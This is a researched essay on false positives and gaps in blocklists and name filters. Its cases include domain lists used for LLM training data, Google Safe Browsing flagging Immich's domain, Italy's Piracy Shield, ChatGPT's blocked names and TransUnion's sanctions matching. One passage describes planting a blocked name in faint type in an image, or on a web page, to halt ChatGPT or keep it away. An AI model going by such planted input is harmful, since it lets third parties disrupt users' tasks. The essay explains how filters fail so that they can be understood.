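A list can also cause errors when somebody uses it for a new purpose. The Toulouse university publishes many lists besides the malware list in the Wisconsin study, and schools usually use them to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). For *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), Penedo, Malartic and colleagues used 4.6 million domains from the collection to keep pornography, fraud and spam out of a language model's training data. They first tested the list on 832 million web pages, of which 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. They then checked every domain with more than 4,000 matches by hand. Fewer than 100 were harmless, including blogging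 platforms and pop culture news sites, but these had so many pages that they made up a significant part of what the list removed. The researchers took these domains off the list, though harmless ones with fewer matches presumably stayed on it.

Those entries may have been reasonable for a school. The adult list includes platforms where only some users post adult material, and a school may be glad to block them entirely, but someone collecting text loses all the other users' writing. Developers still differ in how much they care about this. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a training set whose developers knowingly blocked many harmless sites to make their models less harmful. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) rejects any domain that appears in a Toulouse category before checking its content, even though one of the categories is blogs.

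Search tools now use these lists too. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that answers a query by producing web addresses from memory. Its developers removed 2.6% of the addresses from the larger version's table, mostly because of the Toulouse adult list, so the model can no longer return them. In one test set, the removed addresses were the correct results for 1.2% of traffic from people looking for a particular site. Nobody has reported how many of the removals were mistakes.

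### Rules for combining lists

If every list has gaps, an operator may want to use several at once. The simplest rule is to block anything that appears on any of them, while a more cautious rule blocks only what appears on at least two.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 links, 100 are harmful. Each of three threat lists contains 30 of the harmful links and, by mistake, 100 of the harmless ones. If the lists were statistically independent, the cautious rule of blocking only links that appear on at least two lists would catch about 22 harmful links and block almost no harmless ones.

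Real lists are not independent. They contain different threats because their curators look in different places. They can also share mistakes, since verdicts seem to spread from one vendor to another, as Liu and colleagues suspected at Palo Alto Networks. So suppose instead that 6 harmful links are on two lists and 1 is on all three, while 12 harmless links are on two lists and 2 are on all three. These numbers are invented, but they change the result completely:

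| Rule | Independent lists: caught | Independent lists: wrongly blocked | Dependent lists: caught | Dependent lists: wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one list | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Block on any match | 66 | 300 | 82 | 284 |
| Require two lists | 22 | under 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Require all three | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With dependent lists, blocking on any match produces nearly three times as many wrong blocks as using a single list. Requiring a match on two lists removes most of those wrong blocks, but it also misses 75 of the 82 detections, and two thirds of the remaining blocks are wrong.

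Three filtering DNS services also showed little overlap in the domains they blocked. Nettersheim, Arlt and Rademacher (2024), in *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection*, collected 1.2 million domains, largely by loading popular websites and recording every domain that the pages contacted. In December 2023 they checked these domains with the services, run by Quad9, Cisco and Cloudflare. Between them, the services blocked 5,784 domains. The published totals imply that only 305 of these were blocked by more than one service, and all three blocked 7.

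Nettersheim and colleagues also looked the domains up on VirusTotal. At least one vendor flagged 8.8% of them (some 94,700) as malicious or suspicious, but all vendors agreed on only 141. In many disputed cases, more than 80% of the vendors considered the domain harmless. The researchers didn't investigate which vendors were right. Still, an agent that refused every domain that at least one vendor had flagged would lose access to about one in eleven of the domains that ordinary websites use.

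Counting votes also assumes that the lists cover the same thing, which is often false. A malware server's absence from a phishing list isn't evidence that the server is safe. Vallina and colleagues warn in their slides that there is no obvious way to merge services whose categories differ in size, scope and meaning.

An operator can instead use different lists for different purposes. Li and colleagues advise giving more weight to accuracy and speed when a firewall blocks automatically, provided that wrong blocks do more harm than missed threats. Broad coverage matters more when a person investigates each match and can discard the errors. For an agent, only a list with a good record would block a page outright, and a match on a broader list would prompt a closer look at the page.

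### What the lists miss

*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček et al., 2026) measured how many new scams get past the best-known filters. Its AI agent, also called ReDence, investigates a website by clicking through it, filling in forms with invented details and checking the site's claims elsewhere. From 1 to 28 October 2026, the researchers ran the agent on domains from a public log of new security certificates. It examined 552,809 working websites and flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 of these were scams.

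The researchers opened each scam site in Chrome as soon as ReDence had flagged it, with the strictest protection switched on. Google Safe Browsing, Chrome's blocklist, detected 16.3% of the sites. Microsoft's SmartScreen detected 15.2%, Malwarebytes Browser Guard 16.0% and Norton Safe Web 20.1%. Together, the four detected 27.5%, only about seven percentage points more than Norton alone.

The researchers reported every site to all four companies. Seven days later, Safe Browsing detected 33.0% of the sites, and Norton still detected the most, at 46.1%. Some of that increase would have happened without the reports.

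These percentages apply only to scams that ReDence found, and most of the sites were probably very new, which makes them hardest for any list to catch. The results also depended heavily on the type of scam. Safe Browsing initially detected 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal passwords but only 7.9% of the others, such as fake shops, loans and job offers. Among 793 scams involving online purchases, it caught 12.5%. An agent comparing prices for a user would therefore get little protection from Safe Browsing against newly opened fake shops.

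Lists of attackers' servers have gaps too. *BotScan* (2026) reports finding 183 live servers that control networks of hijacked devices. At least one VirusTotal vendor flagged 144 of them, and the public list URLhaus contained 132. IBM's X-Force rated only 30 as malicious and the other 153 as harmless. The servers missing from these lists are true gaps only if BotScan identified them correctly.

Over-blocking and under-blocking coexist because they have different causes. Wrong entries come mostly from shared servers, hacked sites that have since recovered, and definitions that are too broad. Lists miss threats that are too new or outside their subject. If a malware list blocks GitHub's address and misses a fake shop, fixing both errors means removing that address and adding a separate list of fake shops.

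## Google Safe Browsing and the immich.cloud domain

Google Safe Browsing missed most of the new scam sites in the ReDence test, but it also blocks harmless sites. In October 2025 it flagged every site under `immich.cloud`, a domain that belongs to the makers of Immich, an open-source program for storing photos and videos. Immich is self-hosted, meaning people install it on their own servers instead of giving their pictures to a company such as Google.

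*Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) gives the Immich team's account. Early in the month, the team started getting full-page red warnings on its own sites, including its internal tools. Some users complained that browsers were flagging their private copies of Immich too. Visitors could get past the warning by clicking "Details" and then a small link, but most people don't. After a few days the team realised the warning wouldn't go away on its own. The official way to appeal was through Search Console, Google's service for website owners, which requires a Google account.

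In Search Console, Google accused the sites of trying to trick people into installing unwanted software or revealing personal information. The addresses it listed belonged to "preview environments", copies of Immich that developers use to try out a proposed change. They included `pr-22838.preview.internal.immich.cloud` and its login page. The Immich team replied that these were its own copies of its own product and impersonated nobody. Google lifted the warning a day or two later, but flagged the whole domain again after the team created a new preview.

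The team doesn't know how Google found the new preview. Rasmussen's best guess is that Google crawls GitHub, where a public comment gives each preview's address. That is plausible, but new host names can also appear in public certificate logs, where ReDence looked for scams. Google may also have rescanned an older preview at about the same time.

Google does not seem to have commented publicly on the case, though its general *Web Risk advisory* says it sometimes lists safe sites by mistake. Rasmussen announced that the previews would move to a separate domain, `immich.build`, so that another warning would not affect the team's other sites. An update to It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* says a team member confirmed that the team had to leave its `.cloud` addresses. There seem to be no public reports of how `immich.build` has fared since.

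### Why a genuine login page looks like a fake

A phishing page usually copies a well-known login page but is hosted on a domain that the real company doesn't own. Experts who labeled suspicious addresses by hand for *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) looked for this mismatch, such as an unknown site showing PayPal's login image, as one sign of phishing.

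The rule works for PayPal because its login page belongs only on PayPal's own domains. But every Immich installation has the same login page, on whatever domain its owner chose, so a genuine installation fits the description of a fake. Checking where the page sends the password doesn't help much, since a genuine installation also sends it to a server that Immich's developers usually don't control.

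This explanation is an inference, because Google hasn't said what its detectors reacted to, but owners of other self-hosted programs report similar trouble. In the forum thread *my emby server has been flagged as a deceptive site*, about the media server Emby, one owner said he got the warning 12 hours after connecting a new domain to his home server. Another noticed that Google seemed to flag only the login pages. Matomo, which makes self-hosted web analytics software, says on a help page that false warnings are more likely on new sites and cheap shared hosting. These anecdotes come from people who had a problem, so they don't show how common it is.

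An appeal can't permanently fix this kind of error if Google clears only the addresses it has already flagged, because the next preview has the same login page at a new address.

### How the warning spread to the rest of the domain

Even if the previews had been phishing pages, Google had no need to block the team's other sites. Under Google's matching rules, a browser that checks a preview looks up four versions of its host:

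- `immich.cloud`
- `internal.immich.cloud`
- `preview.internal.immich.cloud`
- `pr-22838.preview.internal.immich.cloud`

The warning appeared across the whole domain, so Google had evidently listed `immich.cloud` itself. An entry for `preview.internal.immich.cloud` would have covered every present and future preview without affecting the rest of the domain.

Rasmussen concludes that one flagged subdomain is apparently enough to get a whole domain flagged. His own list names two subdomains, but the web host Namecheap describes a case that began with one. Chrome identified a single customer's site on Namecheap's EasyWP service as infected, then flagged all EasyWP subdomains, which affected thousands of sites. Customers who used their own domain names were not affected.

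According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Malware On Your Subdomains* (2011), Google employee John Mueller wrote in 2011 that Google may assume a general problem with a domain if it finds malicious content on a "significant number" of its subdomains. *Google's Malware Warnings Can Be Subdomain or Subfolder Specific*, from the same site, reports a discussion in which he said that Google keeps its labels as specific as it can, and may flag one blog on `blogspot.com` without flagging the rest, but that it is often hard to tell which part of a site is infected. Both statements are about malware, and Google may have changed its methods since.

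### What the Public Suffix List can fix

Software uses the Public Suffix List to determine where one owner's domain ends and another's begins. The list was created to fix a problem with cookies, the small pieces of data that let a website recognise a returning visitor. According to the list's website, browsers used to stop sites from setting a cookie for all of `.com` but allowed one for all of `.co.uk`, which every site under that ending would then receive. There is no formula for where registrations begin under each ending, so volunteers maintain the list.

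The list also has a private section for people, such as hosting providers, who own an ordinary domain and give out subdomains to "mutually-untrusting parties". In *Google Safe Browsing incident*, Selin (2025) describes how Google flagged his hosting service, `statichost.eu`, for about six hours in September 2025. Each customer's site had an address such as `site-name.statichost.eu`, and phishers had set up a number of sites over a weekend. Google blocked the legitimate sites along with the phishing ones. Selin deleted the phishing sites and asked for a review, and Google lifted the block. He now puts customers' sites on `statichost.page` and has applied to have that domain listed.

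Once it is on the list, browsers that follow Google's rules will treat customers' sites there like those on `github.io`, and an entry for the whole platform will no longer block them. Listing might not have prevented all the damage in September, because the warning also appeared on some customers' sites that used their own domains.

Immich's case is different because one team controlled all the subdomains. Adding `immich.cloud` to the list would have separated the map server at `tiles.immich.cloud` from the previews, but not the internal tools, which share `internal.immich.cloud` with the previews. Moving the previews to another domain protects all the other sites. With either measure, Google could still mistake a new preview for a phishing page.

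Getting a domain onto the Public Suffix List takes time because volunteers review each request. Some review is needed, since a criminal who got a domain listed could give every new subdomain a clean reputation. Companies that use the list must then update their copies. In *Request* (Kevin, 2026), a user of the hosting platform Vercel complained that Vercel still treated `ae.kg` as a single site after the domain was added to the list.

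### Why defenders block whole hosts

Subdomains can be free, and attackers can create them faster than anyone can list them. In *Protecting users from malware hosted on bulk subdomain services* (2011), Google reported that people often registered subdomains thousands at a time, and that it had sometimes found more than 50,000 malware domains at a single provider. If each one is blocked only after it appears, it can infect visitors in the meantime. Google therefore announced that in severe cases it might flag a provider's whole domain.

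At about the same time, Google removed every site under `co.cc` from its search results. A company gave these subdomains away for free, and spammers had registered large numbers of them. Virus Bulletin's *Google delists all .co.cc domains from its index* (2011) quotes Google's Matt Cutts as saying that Google acts against an entire free host if "a very large fraction" of its sites are spam or low quality.

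The fraction of a host's sites that are malicious determines how many harmless sites are hit when the whole host is blocked. Blocking a host with 10,000 sites has a precision of 90% if 9,000 of them are malicious, but only 1% if 100 are. Since 100 phishing sites may well look like a "significant number", a rule based on counts treats large hosts more harshly than small ones with the same share of malicious sites.

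People who had lost harmless `co.cc` sites, including a university course site, protested in comments on Google's post. One argued that 50,000 bad sites were few among the 11 million he believed `co.cc` had, although Google hadn't named the provider its 50,000 figure came from. The security company TrendLabs called the ban ineffective, according to iTnews' *TrendLabs swipes Google freehost ban*.

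Hosts can also make bulk abuse harder. A speaker in ICANN's *SSAC Lightning Talks* (2026) summarised research on phishers' domain registrations. The research linked a one-dollar price cut to 49% more malicious registrations and found that simple checks of a customer's e-mail address or phone number reduced abuse by 70%. These figures are for companies that sell domains, but a free host could use the same checks.

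### Shared network addresses and Italy's Piracy Shield

Unrelated websites can share an IP address as well as a domain, and a filter that blocks the address blocks all of them. The best measurements of this come from Piracy Shield, Italy's system for blocking illegal football streams. Copyright holders enter addresses and host names, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, checks the entries first.

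On 1 February 2024, a copyright holder's request led to a block on one IP address of the content delivery network Cloudflare, which made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. On 19 October, another request led to a block on a single hostname, `drive.usercontent.google.com`. Millions of people depended on this host, which Google Drive and YouTube need, and both services stopped working in Italy. The authorities lifted the block after about five and a half hours, but problems continued through the next day because DNS servers had cached it.

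Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025), in *90th Minute*, measured the less famous damage. AGCOM keeps the blocklist secret, so they took a leaked copy and checked it against two websites where anyone can look up single entries. By 4 June 2025 it contained 10,918 IP addresses, 98.6% of them still blocked. The researchers then searched DNS records for other sites that depended on the blocked entries and found 7,114 host names. Of these, 1,931 responded to a web request, and the researchers inspected the pages by hand:

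| What the page was | Host names |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to streaming | 510 |
| Related to streaming | 617 |
| Impossible to classify | 804 |

Blocked IP addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated sites, with all 508 on only 131 addresses (1.2% of those on the list). They included the sites of a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant, as well as 19 Albanian websites that shared one address.

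The comparison makes blocking by name look safer than it is. Sommese and colleagues assumed that every host name on the list had carried illegal streams, so they would not have counted an error like the Google Drive block. Their total is also a minimum, because their records don't cover the whole internet and they only classified sites that still responded.

A blocked IP address can also pass to someone else. A streamer can rent an address and abandon it after the block, which then affects the next customer. Among addresses leased through one marketplace, 250 had gone to different companies while still on the blocklist. A Portuguese hosting company unknowingly rented a blocked address, which disrupted 325 domains for 16 days. It noticed only when its e-mails stopped reaching Italian customers. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to remove an entry, but they first have to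 discover it. Sites that had been blocked this way in the past were blocked for about 320 days on average.

Meanwhile, the streamers moved to new addresses, and 4,039 of the 6,630 blocked host names with usable records later pointed to at least one that wasn't on the list. Sommese said in June 2026 that the damage was continuing and that neither AGCOM nor the government had acted on the study.

### Why clearing one list may not clear the others

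According to Contentstack's *Troubleshooting Browser "Dangerous Site" Warnings*, Firefox, Safari, Brave and Opera use Safe Browsing, as Chrome does, so one Google verdict produces warnings in all of them. Google also offers its lists to other developers through a service called Web Risk. When Google corrects a verdict, the correction reaches all these programs as long as they keep their data up to date.

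A vendor that copies a verdict into its own list may never receive the correction. Choo and colleagues looked for signs of copying in VirusTotal's reports on 1.58 billion addresses from July 2019 to January 2022, which included results from 95 scanners. Among scanners that detect phishing, 27% overlapped strongly with another scanner in the addresses they flagged, compared with 5% of scanners that detect malware. Some scanners also gave similar verdicts one after the other. For example, Webroot and alphaMountain.ai had similar patterns of phishing verdicts, and Webroot was always first.

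This pattern is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, because two companies with similar methods could flag the same pages, one faster than the other. Only 3% of the phishing scanners agreed strongly on the type of attack, which suggests that many did some of their own work.

Even without copying, a verdict can remain after the page it describes is gone. Choo and colleagues found an address that no longer existed but that Fortinet and Webroot still flagged. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* tells owners to try a new scan and then write to the vendor responsible, because VirusTotal can't change a vendor's verdict. An owner may therefore need to have each wrong verdict corrected separately.

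In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari* (2026), a developer reported that Safari blocked his site, `lastfix.app`, even though Google listed no problems with it and Chrome opened it normally. He moved the site to `lastfix.video` and redirected visitors from the old address, and within hours Safari was warning about the new domain too. He found that Safari stores data from Google and Apple in separate folders, and concluded that Apple keeps its own list. He suspects that the redirect passed the old domain's bad reputation to the new one, but Apple hasn't confirmed this.

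### The map that kept working

Immich's maps apparently still loaded while people were getting red warnings. The program builds each map from small images, called tiles, which a script requests from `tiles.immich.cloud`. According to Rasmussen, the maps kept loading because users don't open the tile server directly.

Chrome's design supports his explanation. Chromium's *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation* says that Chrome checks a page's address when a user goes to it. But 9to5Google quotes a Google announcement that Chrome would stop checking the addresses of sub-resources, which are the images, scripts and data that a page loads. Google's reason was that large attacks through sub-resources had become rare.

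An agent's access to `immich.cloud` would have depended on how it opened pages. An agent that controls an ordinary Chrome browser would probably have seen the same red warning page as a person. One that downloads pages with a simple program would have read them without a warning, because such a program checks pages against Safe Browsing only if its developer adds that step. Companies that sell agents rarely say whether their agents do this check. An agent without it avoids Google's false positives but also loses protection from real phishing pages.

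Adding the check can also make an agent stricter than Chrome. If an operator checks every request against Google's list, including requests that scripts make, an entry for `immich.cloud` also blocks the map tiles. A coding agent testing a new version of Immich might then conclude that the map is broken and try to repair working code.

Even in Chrome, an agent might read a page before the warning appears, because Chrome delays the page only while it checks a list stored on the computer. Slower checks with Google's servers run while the page loads. If those checks fail repeatedly, Chrome relies on the stored list for a while, according to Google (2024).

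Site owners and agents can both miss a block if the software they use doesn't check the Safe Browsing list. When customers told Selin that `statichost.eu` was down, he opened it in his usual browser and it worked. He saw the warning only when he tried Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. An agent with a simple fetch tool could likewise read a page without trouble, then recommend a link that opens on a red warning for the user.

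## Blocked names at ChatGPT and TransUnion

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message and ended the chat. Users on Reddit and social media tried other names and within about a week had found five more with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) gives most of the known background, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* adds Scorza's:

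| Blocked name | Probably refers to | Known complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | An Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements |
| Jonathan Turley | A law professor at George Washington University | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, which he made public in April 2023 |
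| Guido Scorza | An Italian data protection expert | He wrote in 2023 about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | A Harvard law professor | None known |
| David Faber | A news anchor at CNBC | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known |

There may have been more names, since users found these by trial and error.

OpenAI has explained only the Mayer block. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and told The New York Times that the tool had flagged it for privacy protection (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*). A spokesman said of the other names only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The link between the complaints and the other blocks is therefore conjecture. Techdirt criticises Ars Technica for claiming to "know why" when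 it had the same guesses as everyone else.

The guess that complaints led to the blocks is most convincing for Hood. A Techdirt reader reported that Hood's name caused errors in ChatGPT about a month after he threatened to sue. Turley and Scorza also complained, but a complaint doesn't always lead to a block. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT wrote his name without trouble. Zittrain says he never asked OpenAI to exclude him. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* tested whether the blocks were linked to The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. The names of other writers cited in the suit caused no errors.

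OpenAI lifted the Mayer block in the first days of December 2024, but the other five names still broke the chatbot that week. Their status in 2026 is unknown, because nobody seems to have published a recent test. The latest public mention is from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeated Turley's complaint.

### A match on letters

OpenAI hasn't described the filter, but the tests suggest that a separate program searched the model's replies for listed names and ended the chat when it found one. The names caused no errors in the API, which developers use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. So the filter was part of ChatGPT and would not have affected an agent that another company had built on the API.

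404 Media describes a test that suggests the filter checks ChatGPT's replies. A user typed "reyam divad" and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. ChatGPT broke off as before, even though the prompt didn't contain the name in its normal order and only a correct answer would have. OpenAI's statement that its tool had kept the name from appearing in responses is also consistent with a check on replies.

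This process does not determine which David Mayer the reply is about. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list. ChatGPT would refuse the whole task if one student were called David Mayer.

The model couldn't explain the refusals either. After the Mayer block was gone, The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say the name. ChatGPT answered that it wasn't sure why and that it could normally mention any name. A reader who commented on Turley's blog asked a ChatGPT model why it might refuse to discuss a person and got four plausible guesses, including privacy and the risk of defamation. A model has no information about a filter that runs on its output unless a developer supplies it, so an agent's account of why its answer disappeared is weak evidence of the actual cause.

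Neither the company nor the chatbot gave an explanation, so people made up their own. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Many of the posters thought, without evidence, that ChatGPT was protecting David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family.

A blocked name can also reach ChatGPT through an image or a web page. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture of a maths problem with "David Mayer" in faint type could stop a session. Ars Technica expected a web page containing a blocked name to have the same effect when ChatGPT browsed it, and pointed out that a site could add such a name on purpose to keep ChatGPT away. A page could also trigger the filter by accident. Turley is a regular commentator on Fox News, so his name appears on many ordinary pages about American law. If an agent behind this filter summarised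 fifty legal commentaries and one was by Turley, the user could lose the entire summary.

### The theatre historian and the militant

One man named David Mayer, an American theatre historian at the University of Manchester, had suffered from a name filter years before ChatGPT existed.

In October 2015, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs its sanctions, published an entry for Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant. The entry listed 17 other names for him (OFAC, 2015). Most were variant spellings of his own name, but one was "MAYER, David". Listing aliases helps to catch a man who travels under false names, but any of them can also match an innocent person.

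The historian lost mail, had trouble travelling and wondered why anyone would consider him "a denied party", according to a summary of his story by the Counter Extremism Project, which tracks extremist groups. He eventually found the alias by searching Google. His family told The New York Times that the confusion also froze financial transactions and blocked important academic correspondence. The trouble lasted until his death in 2023, at 94.

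The sanctions entry lists Chatayev's date of birth as 14 July 1980, more than 51 years after the historian's, and his birthplace as a village in Chechnya. Anyone who compared either detail with the historian's passport could have cleared him at once.

Techdirt considers the historian a likely reason for the ChatGPT block. OpenAI wouldn't say whether there was a connection. The historian or his family might have asked for a correction, or OpenAI's tool might have reacted to news stories linking the name to terrorism. OpenAI is less likely to have copied the sanctions list, because none of the other five names belongs to a wanted man. Another David Mayer might also have made a privacy request that has never become public.

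### How TransUnion matched names

The best-documented case of matching by name alone comes from American credit reports. TransUnion is one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, which sell lenders information about people's debts and payments. Businesses can face heavy fines for dealing with anyone on OFAC's list. In 2002 TransUnion started selling businesses an add-on called OFAC Advisor, which put an alert on a customer's credit report if the customer's name matched one on the list.

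In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer with his wife. The salesman ran a credit check and then refused to sell him the car because he was on "a terrorist list". The Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a federal appeals court's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, gives the details on the report:

| Person | Name | Born |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Sergio L. Ramirez | 1976 |
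| First supposed match | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | 22 November 1951 |
| Second supposed match | Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera | 14 January in the 1960s |

The salesman could see both birth dates, which ruled Ramirez out, but he declined to check further. He eventually sold the car to Ramirez's wife. Giving a person the final decision doesn't help much if that person accepts the alert without checking it.

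TransUnion left the matching to a vendor, Accuity, whose software compared only first and last names. At first the software also accepted similar spellings, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". TransUnion later required first and last names to match exactly, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. Ramirez still matched because the software ignored middle names and second surnames.

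The court doesn't define that rate. If it is the share of innocent consumers who received an alert, 0.5% is still far too high, because hardly anyone who applies for a car loan is under sanctions. If one applicant in a million were, the software would produce one correct alert and about 5,000 wrong ones for every million applicants, so only about 0.02% of its alerts would be correct. TransUnion could not show that any alert it had sold was correct.

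Sanctions data was the only kind that TransUnion matched by name alone. When it added a tax lien or a bankruptcy to someone's report, it also matched at least one other detail, such as an address, birth date or social security number. TransUnion had been warned about false matches. Sandra Cortez, another car buyer with a false alert, sued in 2005, and in August 2010 a different appeals court said that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. Two months later, OFAC officials criticised any product that "does not include rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting". The software improvements that TransUnion requested from Accuity didn't arrive until 2013.

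Ramirez also had trouble getting the alert removed. He called the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him that his report contained no alert. TransUnion then mailed him a copy of the report that omitted the alert. The next day, it sent a separate letter that called him a "potential match" but didn't explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he was afraid of what might happen. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

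### Who counts as harmed

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. The class included only people who had asked for their own credit report between January and July 2011 and had received the same kind of letter he had. The figure therefore excludes people TransUnion wrongly flagged who did not request a report in those months, even if lenders saw the alert.

TransUnion sent the reports of 1,853 of the 8,185 class members (23%) to potential lenders during the same seven months. The other 6,332 had a false alert on file, but the parties agreed that TransUnion hadn't sent it to a lender in that period. A jury awarded the class about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

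The courts disagreed about whether a wrong match harms anyone before somebody uses it. The Ninth Circuit thought all 8,185 people had faced a real risk, since TransUnion could send their reports to a lender at any time. SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) records that the Supreme Court reversed this decision 5–4. The Court held that only people who have suffered concrete harm can sue for damages in federal court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021), those were the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses.

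The decision was about who may sue, not whether the other 6,332 matches were accurate. But the distinction is useful for judging filters, because the harm from a wrong entry depends on how often somebody looks it up, as it does with blocked domains. The 23% covers only seven months, so lenders may have seen the alert for more of the 8,185 people before or after that period.

### The odds that a match is right

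Suppose a filter lists one person who shares a name with 499 others, and all 500 are equally likely to come up in an agent's work. On average, one in 500 matches on the name then refers to the listed person, a precision of 0.2%, and the rest are name collisions.

An additional detail helps by ruling out namesakes. If a fraction *s* of them share the detail with the listed person by chance, about 499*s* remain, and

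precision ≈ 1 / (1 + 499*s*)

The table assumes that the namesakes' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, that one in 100 lives in the listed person's town, and that one in 10,000 has the same employer. It also assumes that these details are independent of one another.

| What has to match | Namesakes left, on average | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 499 | 0.2% |
| Name and birth year | 8 | 11% |
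| Name and town | 5 | 17% |
| Name, birth year and town | 0.08 | 92% |
| Name and employer | 0.05 | 95% |
| Name and full birth date | 0.02 | 98% |

A birth year alone still leaves the filter wrong eight times out of nine, whereas a full birth date nearly settles the question.

A filter can check a second detail, such as a birth date or employer, only if the text includes it. A credit report normally includes a birth date, so TransUnion had little excuse for not checking it. A chatbot's reply or a web page usually doesn't. If only one page in five about the listed person mentions an employer, a filter that requires a matching employer will miss the other four. When the detail is missing, the operator can block the page, which brings back most of the name collisions, or allow it, which lets most of the listed person's pages through.

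When a filter flags a name, a mismatch in other details is often more useful than a match. A different birth year from the wanted man's nearly rules a person out if both dates are reliable, while the same birth year proves little. A filter can therefore clear many namesakes without identifying them by checking for contradictions, such as a historian who had already retired when the listed man was a teenager. Aliases and false papers weaken this test, since someone who uses a false name may also give a false birth date.

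The assumption that all 500 people are equally likely to come up is also unrealistic. Fame can change the result in either direction:

- If the listed person is famous and accounts for 90% of all mentions of the name, a match on the name alone is right 90% of the time.
- If one of the namesakes is famous and accounts for 99% of the mentions, the other 499 people share the remaining 1%. A match is then right about once in 50,000 times.

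The second case is the worst for an agent. A private person asks a company to block their name, and the filter is mostly triggered by pages about an actor or politician with the same name. The harm is easy to miss if you consider only the person who asked.

A name filter can match the right person and still block a harmless reply. Turley is well known and his name is fairly rare, so ChatGPT's filter probably matched the right man nearly every time. But the harmful output was one invented accusation, and the filter also blocked every accurate reply about his books, columns and testimony to Congress. If one reply in 100 about him would have been defamatory, the filter's precision was 1% at best, even if nobody else shared his name. Precision falls further when other people do share the name. If one match in 500 is about the listed person, and one in 100 replies about that person is harmful,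 only one block in 50,000 stops a harmful reply.

### Entity linking

Entity linking is the task of deciding which person, organisation or place a name in a text refers to. A program usually does this by finding each name in the text, looking up the entries with that name in a reference database, and comparing each entry with the words around the name. It then picks the best match or reports that none fits.

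A database might list the name David Mayer for a theatre historian, an environmentalist and a Chechen militant who used it as an alias. In the sentence "David Mayer wrote about Victorian pantomime," the word "pantomime" strongly suggests the historian, so a filter aimed at the militant should let the sentence pass. "David Mayer was on the flight to Istanbul" contains almost no evidence of which one is meant. A program that has to choose anyway will tend to pick the one people write about most.

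Favoring the most famous person with a name produces good average scores but poor results for obscure people. In a test with 1,000 mentions of a name, 950 of them about a celebrity, a program that always chooses the celebrity would be right 95% of the time but wrong about all 50 mentions of other people. A filter that relied on it would wrongly block those 50 mentions if the celebrity were on the blocklist, and would never enforce a block on an obscure namesake. An operator therefore needs to know the accuracy for the less famous people who share a name, which an overall score can hide.

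The teacher's student is an even harder case, because a schoolchild normally has no entry in any database. The program can get this right only if it can answer that the name matches no one in its records. If it must always choose a candidate, it will misidentify the student as a historian or a militant.

An operator could use a language model, which can take in more context than a database lookup, to check whether a reply is about the listed person. The check would run only after a name had matched, so it would add cost and delay to few replies. But even a better model can't recover facts that are missing from the text. If the text contains only "David Mayer" in a list of thirty names, the model should return "unclear", and the operator needs a rule for that result. For a class list, the rule should be to let the name through, because a name alone isn't an accusation.

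Company names can match ordinary words as well as other companies' names. Some operators don't want their customer-service assistants to mention competitors, and the easiest way to prevent it is a filter that matches the letters of the name. To take two invented examples, an airline that blocked "Delta" would also block directions to the Mississippi Delta, and a phone maker that blocked "Apple" would also block some recipes. Entity linking works better for companies than for private individuals, because companies have database entries and the context usually shows whether a sentence is about an airline or a river.

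### Why a company might still block a name

Language models can damage a person's reputation. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports a complaint by the privacy group Noyb on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children, which would have made it more believable to his neighbours.

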